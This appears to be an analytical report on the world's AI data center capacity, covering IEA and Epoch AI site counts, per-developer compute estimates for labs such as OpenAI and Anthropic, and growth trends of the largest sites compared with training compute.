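The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses satellite images to track what it calls AI factories, advanced data centers designed specifically for AI. In its April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the agency found that the capacity of these centers had more than tripled in 18 months, a growth rate of at least 2.1 times a year. It also warned that not all planned projects would go ahead.

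A later IEA report, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, covers 93 AI factories under construction or expanding. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that their capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, which is growth of at least 2.9 times per year. The IEA expects their capacity to reach 50 GW once all are complete.

Part of this growth probably comes from how the agency chose the sites. A data center still under construction had little or no capacity two years ago, and a group of such sites leaves out older ones that have stopped growing. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of how fast the world's AI power capacity is growing. The same problem affects the back-dated total in Epoch AI's dataset, which rose 5.5 times in a year.

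The IEA's total is similar to Epoch AI's. The IEA's 17 GW is 8% higher than the 15.7 GW of IT power that Epoch AI lists and 17% lower than the 20.4 GW of facility power, and it isn't clear which figure it should match. The lists also differ because Epoch AI's includes sites that have finished expanding. The similar totals suggest that neither group has badly misjudged the power of the large sites. They are weak evidence about how many sites are missing, because both groups rely on satellite images and are likely to miss the same small sites.

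The IEA also estimates that data centers of all types have 120 GW of capacity. If AI data centers have 44 GW, as Epoch AI's coverage implies, they account for more than a third of that. The 90% interval for coverage corresponds to 26 to 68 GW of AI capacity.

### Small, old and foreign sites

More than half of the world's AI computing capacity is missing from the list of sites, and old chips explain little of the gap. Nvidia earned about $50 billion from AI computing between early 2022 and January 2024. At Epoch AI's prices for the chips Nvidia was selling then, that would have bought at most about 1.5 million H100e, or 4% of a world total of 35 million. Older data centers could explain more of the gap, since cloud companies can install new chips in buildings that opened before 2024, which Epoch AI's list would usually leave out.

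Small sites probably account for much of the rest. If the average site under 100 MW had 50 MW of IT power and 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the missing 19 million H100e would fill 380 such sites. Finding them would take far more work than finding the 99 sites already on the list, most of which are larger and better known.

Coverage is much lower outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. On 31 March 2026, the sites in the June dataset had about 4.5 million H100e in the United States and 450,000 elsewhere. If 72% of the world's 20.2 million H100e were in the United States, Epoch AI had found 31% of American capacity but only 8% of capacity elsewhere. It has since added sites in China and Malaysia, so the difference has probably narrowed.

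### Chips that aren't running

The sales total may include chips that are not yet running because they are in a warehouse or in a building waiting for power, which would make coverage look lower than it is. The standard allowance of three months is an average, and the wait could grow if companies buy chips faster than utilities can connect data centers. According to Tom's Hardware, the IEA considers the grid a significant bottleneck and finds that new transmission lines take much longer to build than power plants.

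Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s may include some idle chips, because the company described them as "landed", which could mean either delivered or operating. Epoch AI notes that Amazon also called them fully subscribed, which suggests that customers were using them.

Retired chips have the same effect on coverage as chips that aren't yet running, but there are few of them so far. Epoch AI expects AI chips to last three to six years, so most of those that have reached retirement age date from 2022 or 2023. Even if companies had scrapped every Nvidia chip sold before February 2024, the world total would fall by only about 4%. The effect will grow when the much larger number of chips sold in 2024 and 2025 reach the same age.

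### Double counting

The sum will be too low if sites are missing and too high if the same capacity is counted twice. For example, the June dataset has a leftover entry named "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same dates and capacities as Google's Omaha site. Including it would add 65,000 H100e, or a little over 1%, to the total for March 2026.

Names cause confusion more often. Amazon often uses "Project Rainier" for New Carlisle alone, but Epoch AI also applies the name to a larger project that includes the Mississippi site. Adding a chip count for the whole project to a separate estimate for Mississippi would count that site twice. Epoch AI also calls the Mississippi site both Madison and Canton.

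Neighbouring projects can also be counted twice. In Abilene, Crusoe is building an expansion for Microsoft next to the eight buildings that OpenAI uses. Epoch AI lists the expansion as a separate site and projects that it will have 1.5 million H100e by November 2027. Adding an announced total for the whole Abilene campus to Epoch AI's entry for the expansion would count the expansion's chips twice. Comparing addresses, building numbers and chip owners before adding two entries prevents most of these errors.

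## Assigning capacity to developers, and to training or inference

A list of sites shows where computing capacity is, but the company that uses a site is often not the one that owns or runs it. At Abilene, for example, OpenAI uses Oracle's chips in buildings that Crusoe built. In Epoch AI's June 2026 dataset, the cloud company Fluidstack owns the Lake Mariner site, and Anthropic shares it with G42, an Emirati company. The owner of the chips can also be hard to identify. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic.

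### Colossus 1 and its new user

xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis to train and run its own models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the first 100,000 chips were running in September 2024. By the end of 2025 the site had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100e. xAI was the owner, the operator and, as far as outsiders know, the only user.

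In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска* reports that SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. The deal didn't require any change visible from above, since SpaceX still owned the same chips in the same building.

The dataset lists only one set of users for each site, so it gives Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 on every date back to 2024. Using the user column to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 would add 276,000 H100e that Anthropic didn't yet have, equal to 23% of its estimated total.

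The user could change again. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own October filing puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, under two agreements. The earliest dates for giving notice are in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could be gone by the end of May.

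Adding up sites by user also misses a lot of capacity. At the end of 2025, the sites in the dataset that only OpenAI used had about 400,000 H100e. The dataset lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of two more sites, which together had 580,000 H100e, but doesn't show how they divided the chips. OpenAI's total was probably about 1.7 million, so the sites account for between 23% and 56% of it. The two large Amazon sites account for a little under 60% of Anthropic's capacity. The method works well only for SpaceXAI, because the two Colossus sites held about 90% of its capacity.

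### OpenAI's capacity from its power figures

For OpenAI, researchers can start from the company's own figures for its whole fleet, which rose from 0.2 to 0.6 GW during 2024 and then to 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. They have to decide what kind of power OpenAI meant and which chips were using it.

Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the figures refer to IT power. That is the more common usage in the industry, and treating 1.9 GW as facility power would give a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e.

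To estimate the mix of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's additions each year matched what Nvidia had been selling about a quarter earlier. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so older chips stay in the fleet as new ones arrive. By the end of 2025 this gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. With the IT overhead of 1.14, a Hopper chip needs about 1,454 watts and supplies 1 H100e, while a Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts and supplies 2.53. The conversion is then:

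(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) H100e / (1.48 × 1,454 + 2,090) watts ≈ 945 H100e per MW

1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

This shortcut leaves out OpenAI's older A100 chips. Epoch AI's full model includes them, and its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e.

OpenAI's spending provides a check that doesn't depend on its power figures. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the rate of spending at the end of the year and divided it by the price of renting a chip, which gave 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 H100e and spending gives 506,000. OpenAI's growth rate in 2025 is therefore less well established than its total at the end of that year. Capacity grew by a factor of 4.5 according to the power figures and 3.2 according to spending. The margins of error overlap, and Epoch AI prefers the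 power figures because they apply to a specific date.

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were 11% to 15% of the 12 to 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025.

### The other four developers

Epoch AI has also estimated the capacity of four other developers:

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
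| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Its two main sites |

The interval for SpaceXAI is the narrowest because the company has disclosed how many chips it has in Memphis. The main uncertainty is whether part of the second stage of Colossus 2 was already running in December. A slightly different version of the model in Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000 H100e.

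Anthropic's estimate relies on a figure of 1.4 GW. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* attributes this figure to Anthropic, but according to Epoch AI it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI had an interest in making its lead look large, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per MW, used 52% of the power, and that Nvidia and Google chips, at 977, used the rest:

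0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 861 H100e per MW

1,377 MW × 861 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The mix of chips matters less than the power figure. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. Epoch AI used a press report that the company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. That is 42% as much as OpenAI spent, but the memo gives Anthropic 74% as much power. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company's prospectus has since put the cost of compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, which raises the ratio only to 45%. But spending could understate the fleet, since Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and Trainium and Google chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. The large Amazon sites alone had close to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rents many chips elsewhere,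 which supports a total of around a million H100e.

### Why Google and Meta are the hardest

Researchers know more about the total capacity of Google and Meta than about how much of it goes to their frontier AI laboratories. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks 3.42 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that still counts as DeepMind's, because the cloud business also sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

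3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

Only the division into halves comes from Google. To estimate the other two shares, Epoch AI considered how much Google probably spends on AI research and how DeepMind's business sales compare with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right and half goes to the cloud business, only 10% is left for search, advertising, the consumer version of Gemini and everything else. At least one of these figures is probably wrong or is based on a different definition of compute.

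Meta was running about 1.72 million H100e of its own chips. It uses many of them for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. Some of these systems are large models that need the same kinds of chips as a chatbot. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs gets 52% of Meta's own capacity, and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented chips. The evidence for the 52% is weak. It includes offhand remarks on a podcast and a SemiAnalysis estimate that the lab received about half of the capacity Meta added in 2025. Varying only this share across Epoch AI's range of 33% to 80% would put the lab's total between about 660,000 and 1.47 million H100e.

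A statement by either company about how it divides its chips among uses would narrow these ranges much more than finding more of their buildings would. More buildings would help little, because chips serving advertisements look the same from outside as chips training a frontier model.

Cloud companies run both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips this takes, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total in the table. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used this way, so Epoch AI thinks they are probably missing from OpenAI's total. Including them could raise that total by up to about 25%.

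### Shares of use and shares of ownership

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 22% of the world's operating capacity if chips take one quarter to install, and just under 30% if they take two. Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 30%, and says that including the chips cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add up to 5 percentage points.

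Together, the five developers had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total if we assume the shorter delay. With the longer delay, 6.1 million would be 51% of the total, but that overstates their share because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half is reasonable but not certain.

Ownership is much more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By its figures, Google had about 25% and Meta 11%, which leaves roughly 35% for the other three. The 71% covers acquired chips, including some not yet running.

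The ownership and usage shares overlap, so they can't be added. The chips at Abilene, for example, count as Oracle's by ownership and as OpenAI's by usage. The ownership shares show which companies decide where to install chips and whom to rent them to. The usage shares are the ones to compare with what a developer can train or serve.

### What changed in 2026

Stock-market filings have made SpaceX and Anthropic easier to study. Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 GW of computing capacity on 30 September 2026. Epoch AI's latest estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to 1,586 MW of IT power, up from 1,286 MW before it revised its Colossus 2 estimate in November. SpaceX's figure supports the revision if it refers to IT power, but if it refers to facility power, the older estimate fits just as well, at a peak PUE of 1.32.

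SpaceX now rents out much of this capacity. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, which equal about 278,000 H100e if they are Blackwells. Robonomics estimated in *SpaceX* that around 40% of the chips at Colossus 2 were leased after that deal, including about 95,000 leased to Anthropic. The larger Anthropic deal must have raised that share. At Google's price per H100e, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e. Subtracting both customers' shares from the 1.75 million H100e at the two sites would leave about 540,000 for SpaceX's own models and its smaller customers, less than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

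This calculation is rough, because older chips rent for less and prices have been rising. Anthropic also won't have the full capacity until December, and some of it may come from new construction. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* reports that the company expects to have about 3 GW by the end of the year. Still, SpaceX's growing total is no longer a good estimate of the compute used for its own Grok models.

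Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, gives no capacity in gigawatts and no breakdown by type of chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI can identify some of the company's added capacity from data center sites. Colossus 1 added about 280,000 H100e and New Carlisle about 200,000 in the first half of 2026, which would bring Anthropic to nearly 1.7 million by mid-year without counting any other supplier.

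OpenAI hasn't published a newer power figure as precise as the one for 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. Since newer chips provide more compute per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple.

### Training, experiments and inference

The best evidence on what developers do with their compute also comes from their spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute spending roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after R&D took a larger share the year before. Final training runs had earlier taken less than a quarter of its R&D compute spending. If that pattern continued in 2025, they took less than an eighth of all its compute. An eighth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 220,000 H100e.

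Anthropic's prospectus has more recent figures. Tom's Hardware used them to estimate how the company divided its compute spending:

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
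| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the total in 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Internal use includes Anthropic staff running Claude models, which is also inference, so the total share of inference could be well above 27%. The figures also don't separate final training runs from experiments.

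These are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of chips. For example, Anthropic pays more for capacity it rents at short notice. It says customers wanted more compute than it had, so the low share spent on serving them doesn't mean demand was low.

Revenue is a poor guide to inference compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. An analyst who assumed that the two grow at the same rate would have overestimated the growth in serving costs by a factor of six.

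Observers can tell very little from a building about how its capacity is split between training and inference. SpaceX said in its filing that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 while SpaceX was renting out part of its capacity there. Colossus 1 was originally a training site for xAI's models, but when Anthropic rented it, Anthropic said the extra capacity would directly improve its paid Claude subscriptions. Anthropic treats all its compute as one shared resource, so how it uses a given site may change from week to week.

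A site's size limits how large a training run it can host by itself, but the actual run may be much smaller. Meta said in 2024 that it would train frontier models on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but the largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. Chip type is a weak clue, since an operator with many H20s probably bought them for inference. Heat from a building shows that its computers are busy, but outsiders need a statement from the developer or a breakdown of its spending to learn what the computers are doing.

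### How long developers can outgrow the world

In 2025 the five developers' combined capacity grew about 4.2 times, while the world's grew about three times. Developers can keep this up only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Each year, their share changes by the ratio of the two growth factors:

share after t years = starting share × (developers' growth / world growth)ᵗ

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of the 16 million then running. Suppose their capacity keeps growing four times a year. The table shows their share if the world total grows three times a year, as it did in 2025, or 2.6 times, which is closer to what recent chip sales imply:

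| End of year | World grows 3× a year | World grows 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 18% |
| 2026 | 24% | 28% |
| 2027 | 33% | 43% |
| 2028 | 43% | 67% |
| 2029 | 58% | over 100% |
| 2030 | 77% | – |

If world capacity grows at the slower rate, by the end of 2029 the two companies would need more chips than exist. They would have to slow down well before that, because Google, Meta and Chinese companies need chips too. If the two could get at most half of the total, they would reach that limit in mid-2029 in the first case and in the spring of 2028 in the second. Their growth would then fall to the world's rate. At 2.6 times a year, capacity doubles every 8.7 months instead of every six.

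If all five developers grow this fast, they have less room to keep doing so. Together they start with 38% of the world's compute, so growing fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold would bring their share to 80% by the middle of 2028.

A developer can gain capacity by renting from another developer. The Colossus 1 deal increased Anthropic's capacity by nearly a quarter of its 2025 total, but took the same amount from SpaceXAI. Developers as a group can grow their capacity faster only by adding new chips or taking over capacity from users outside the group.

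Developers could also keep increasing their compute fourfold each year if the whole industry's compute grew that fast. Epoch AI calculates that this would require global spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, even though chips keep providing more computing per dollar. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and the largest cloud companies have been increasing theirs by about 70% a year.

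## Measuring how fast the largest sites grow

The capacity of the record site, the largest in the world on a given date, is a steadier measure of growth than the total for all known sites, because finding another 50 MW site raises the total but not the record. The largest sites are also the least likely to be missed, since they cover a lot of ground, attract press coverage, and are mostly what Epoch AI looks for first.

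Epoch AI thinks its list of records probably lacks at least one, and it may have missed a large site outside the United States. But a missing site matters only if it was larger than every other site at the time, and only until another site overtook it.

### The records since August 2024

In June 2026, Epoch AI listed every record for computing capacity since Colossus 1 launched in August 2024:

| Date | Site | Owner | Capacity |
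|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2024 | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 H100e |
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 H100e |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 H100e |
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 H100e |
| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 H100e |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 H100e |
| 27 February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 H100e |
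| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 H100e |
| 28 May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 H100e |

Epoch AI mentions ten past records, but its data contain these nine, which reproduce its published trend. Colossus 1 was the largest site for almost ten months. Over the following year the record changed hands five times among Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Epoch AI therefore fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the nine capacities, a method called a log-linear fit. The slope of the line is:

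slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is the date of each record in years, y is the natural logarithm of its capacity, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. For the nine records, the two sums are 4.27 and 3.60:

4.27 / 3.60 = 1.185

e^1.185 = 3.3

The record therefore grew 3.3 times a year, which means it doubled about every seven months.

Comparing the record on two dates is simpler but much less reliable. The record was 370,000 H100e in early December 2025 and 1,475,000 a year later, four times as much. But New Carlisle raised the record to 470,000 on 23 December 2025, so if no site sets a new record before 23 December 2026, the same comparison on that day will give growth of only 3.1 times.

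### How far errors could move the trend

The nine records lie close to the fitted line, and their scatter alone would give a 90% interval of about 2.9 to 3.7 times a year. That interval does not include errors in the estimates themselves, some of which affect several records at once. For example, New Carlisle set three of the nine records, so a mistake about its chips would shift all three.

Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations to see how much such errors could matter. In each, it randomly changed the capacities and dates of all the sites, worked out which sites would then have held the record, and fitted a new line. It assumed an 80% chance that a record holder's true capacity is within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate and that its true date is within three months of the estimate. For other sites, which it had researched less, it used a factor of 1.5 and six months.

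In the middle 90% of the simulations, growth was between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, equivalent to a doubling time of five to ten months. Epoch AI calls this an illustrative range, not a true confidence interval.

Choosing the record holders again in each simulation probably biased the results. The site at the top of a list of uncertain estimates is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. When Epoch AI later studied records in power, it kept the same record holders in every simulation to avoid this problem.

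Prometheus may be a real example of the same bias. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 760,000 H100e in late May 2026. By September, it estimated that the site had only 493 MW of IT power in May. At the site's current ratio of about 1,140 H100e per megawatt, that is around 560,000 H100e, well below the 690,000 at New Carlisle. The same calculation gives about 390,000 for February, when New Carlisle had 470,000, so Prometheus probably never held the record.

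### What Colossus 2 does to the trend

Colossus 2 took the record in June 2026 with 1,112,000 H100e, about a third more than the trend predicted for that date. The revised estimate of 1,475,000 is a new record, but Epoch AI hasn't said when the site reached that level.

A statement by Elon Musk helps to date Epoch AI's latest estimate. He said that 550,000 GPUs were working at Colossus 2 as of 25 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. Epoch AI's June estimate corresponds to 440,000 chips and its latest one to about 584,000. If SpaceX kept adding chips at its average pace between June and September, it reached 584,000 in late October. Musk's number may be less precise than it sounds, since 550,000 is also the number of chips xAI planned for the site in 2025, according to an older Epoch AI database.

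Adding both Colossus 2 records to the original nine changes the sums in the formula to 6.75 and 5.41:

6.75 / 5.41 = 1.248

e^1.248 = 3.5

The table shows how the result depends on which records are included:

| Records in the fit | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The original nine | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| The nine and Colossus 2 in June 2026 | 3.4× | 6.7 months |
| The nine and both Colossus 2 records | 3.5× | 6.7 months |
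| Both Colossus 2 records, without Prometheus | 3.6× | 6.5 months |
| The nine and later records if Colossus 2 didn't exist | 2.9× | 7.7 months |

The last row replaces Colossus 2 with the sites that would otherwise have set records. These are New Carlisle, which reached 818,000 H100e on 19 October according to Epoch AI, and Abilene, which reached 1,019,000 on 1 November.

One company's project accounts for the difference between estimated growth of 2.9 and 3.5 times a year. Smaller changes to the data have much less effect. Raising the estimate for Colossus 2 by a third barely affected the trend, because the new figure is only about 15% above the original trend line in late October. Moving the date of the last record to 25 September or 30 November would change the growth estimate to 3.6 or 3.4 times a year, respectively.

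The fit includes only the dates on which a site set a record, so it shows a slowdown late. If nobody builds a larger site for a year, the fitted growth rate stays the same throughout that year. It falls only when the next record is set, and only if that record is below the fitted line.

### The record in power

Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity. In September 2026, Epoch AI found six records for IT power since mid-2024:

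| Date | Site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2024 | Papillion | 237 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| 23 March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |

In a log-linear fit, the record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year (90% interval 1.9 to 2.7), doubling about every ten months (8 to 13 months). New Carlisle's Trainium chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so the site is more prominent here than in the list for computing capacity.

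Epoch AI also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors in the power and date of each of the six records. Growth ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, extending further below the central estimate of 2.3 than above it. Random errors in dates tend to flatten the line because they spread the records over more time without changing their size. Epoch AI therefore uses the fit to the original data as its central estimate instead of the average of the simulations.

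The latest estimate for Colossus 2 hardly changes the power trend either. Including the estimate of 1,246 MW for late October leaves growth at 2.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first in early November, with 1,037 MW. If New Carlisle did briefly hold the record in October, before Colossus 2 overtook it again, growth falls to 2.2 times a year.

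Dividing the growth in computing capacity by the growth in power shows how much chips have contributed:

3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4

Computing per watt at the largest sites thus grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and the rest of the growth came from using more power. This estimate is approximate because the two trends have different record holders. The statistical error in the two fits alone gives a range of about 1.2 to 1.7.

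Comparisons between individual sites give rates of improvement both above and below 1.4 times a year. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100e per megawatt in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1,175 in June 2026, an improvement of 1.3 times a year. Papillion started with only 340 H100e per megawatt, so comparing it with Colossus 2 gives almost 2 times a year.

### The longer series, from 2019 to 2025

Two years is a short period for measuring a trend. Pilz and colleagues covered six years, from the start of 2019 to February 2025, and found slower growth. They kept the 389 systems in their dataset that they were confident were real and operational, then fitted their trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. Using the top ten gave them far more data than using only the record holders.

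| Quantity, for leading systems | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity, 16-bit | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit | 1.6× |
| Power | 2.0× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Computing per watt | 1.34× |

The first figure follows from the next two, since 1.6 times as many chips, each 1.6 times as fast, give about 2.5 times the capacity. The 16-bit speed of newly released AI chips grew by a factor of only 1.38 a year, but the leading systems tended to use the best chips available. Nvidia's V100 supplied most of the capacity at first, followed by the A100 and then the H100.

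Power and cost roughly doubled each year. By March 2025 the leading system was Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips, about 300 MW of power and hardware worth an estimated $7 billion.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 10% of the total performance of all AI chips produced until 2025 and about 15% of the chips that the largest companies owned. It includes a larger share, about half, of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

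Low coverage doesn't distort a growth rate if the missing share stays the same, but here it may have changed. Government laboratories, which usually publicise their supercomputers, owned many of the leading systems in 2019. Companies own most of the recent ones and often keep them secret. If the dataset is missing more of the largest systems from recent years than from early ones, true growth was faster than 2.5 times a year. The published 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7 reflects the scatter of the known systems, so it doesn't account for missing ones.

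### Whether growth has sped up

Some of the gap between the two studies' growth rates, 2.5 and 3.3 times a year, arises because they measured different things. An actual increase from 2.5 to 3.3 would be a large acceleration, shortening the doubling time from nine months to seven.

All of Epoch AI's record holders since 2024 belong to companies, while the older series also includes government systems. The growth rate for company systems alone is therefore the fairer comparison. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the public sector.

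The number format also matters. The V100 has no faster 8-bit mode for the matrix arithmetic used in training, whereas the H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Measuring the older series in 8-bit would therefore roughly double its total growth over the six years, which adds a factor of about 1.12 a year:

2.7 × 1.12 ≈ 3.0

Switching Epoch AI's records to 16-bit would barely change their growth rate, because nearly all the chips at these sites run twice as fast in 8-bit. Adjusting for number format therefore lowers the older growth rate without raising the newer one. After both adjustments, the two rates are about 3.0 and 3.3 times a year.

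The start date has a large effect on both series. Epoch AI starts in August 2024 because large AI sites began to open then and its coverage became good enough. The trend to May 2026 is 3.3 times a year from Papillion, 3.1 from Colossus 1 three weeks later, and 2.8 from February 2025. With the two Colossus 2 records included, all three start dates give between 3.3 and 3.5, so the newer data make the faster rate more credible.

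In the older series, growth looks slow when measured from Summit, a machine that was far ahead of its time. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leading AI supercomputer in January 2019, with 27,648 V100s and 13 MW of power. Colossus 1 had a little over 50 times its performance in March 2025, which implies growth of only about 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.5 times from the fit to the top ten. Pilz and colleagues found other systems from 2017 and 2018 that were also well above the later trend, but left them out of the fit because their data before 2019 were too limited. They also note that scientists used these machines mostly for research rather than large AI training runs.

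The number of chips gives a clearer sign of acceleration. The first stage of Colossus 1 had 100,000 chips in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 584,000 in late October 2026. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, compared with 1.6 in the older series, while speed per chip grew about 1.5 times a year. Companies may have started adding chips faster without getting faster improvements in each chip. But this compares two sites built by one company, and growth in power, which should also reflect faster building, rose only from 2.0 to 2.3 times a year, which is within Epoch AI's margin of error.

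Both studies put the leading site in early 2025, Colossus 1, at 200,000 H100e. If the record had grown 2.5 times a year from then on, it would have reached about 940,000 H100e in late October 2026. Colossus 2 had about 1,475,000 by then, and Abilene probably passed 940,000 within days. The record has therefore grown faster than the older trend since early 2025, but two years of data from a handful of projects can't show whether that will last.

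## Comparing site growth with the growth of training compute

The record site's computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since August 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, by a factor of 4 to 5 a year in most estimates. If both rates continued, developers would eventually want to train models that no single site could handle. For now, the largest sites could support much bigger training runs than any publicly known.

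### How researchers measured the training trend

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. When a paper described a model in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations per training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. It could use both methods for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012 that trained on two graphics chips for five or six days. Counting operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the chip method gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

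OpenAI argued that the compute used to train one model mattered more than the capacity of the biggest data center, because it was more likely to indicate how powerful the best models were. The two could differ greatly because a training run could use only so many chips at once.

Growth soon fell far below tenfold a year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) cites Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Had OpenAI's trend continued, compute would have grown several hundredfold.

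Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's analysis. They found that a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, using about 100 times as much compute as ordinary models of the time. A single line through both groups is too steep if it ends just after the jump, and too flat if it starts there. They therefore fitted the two groups separately:

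| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 selected systems | 2012–2018 | about 10× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
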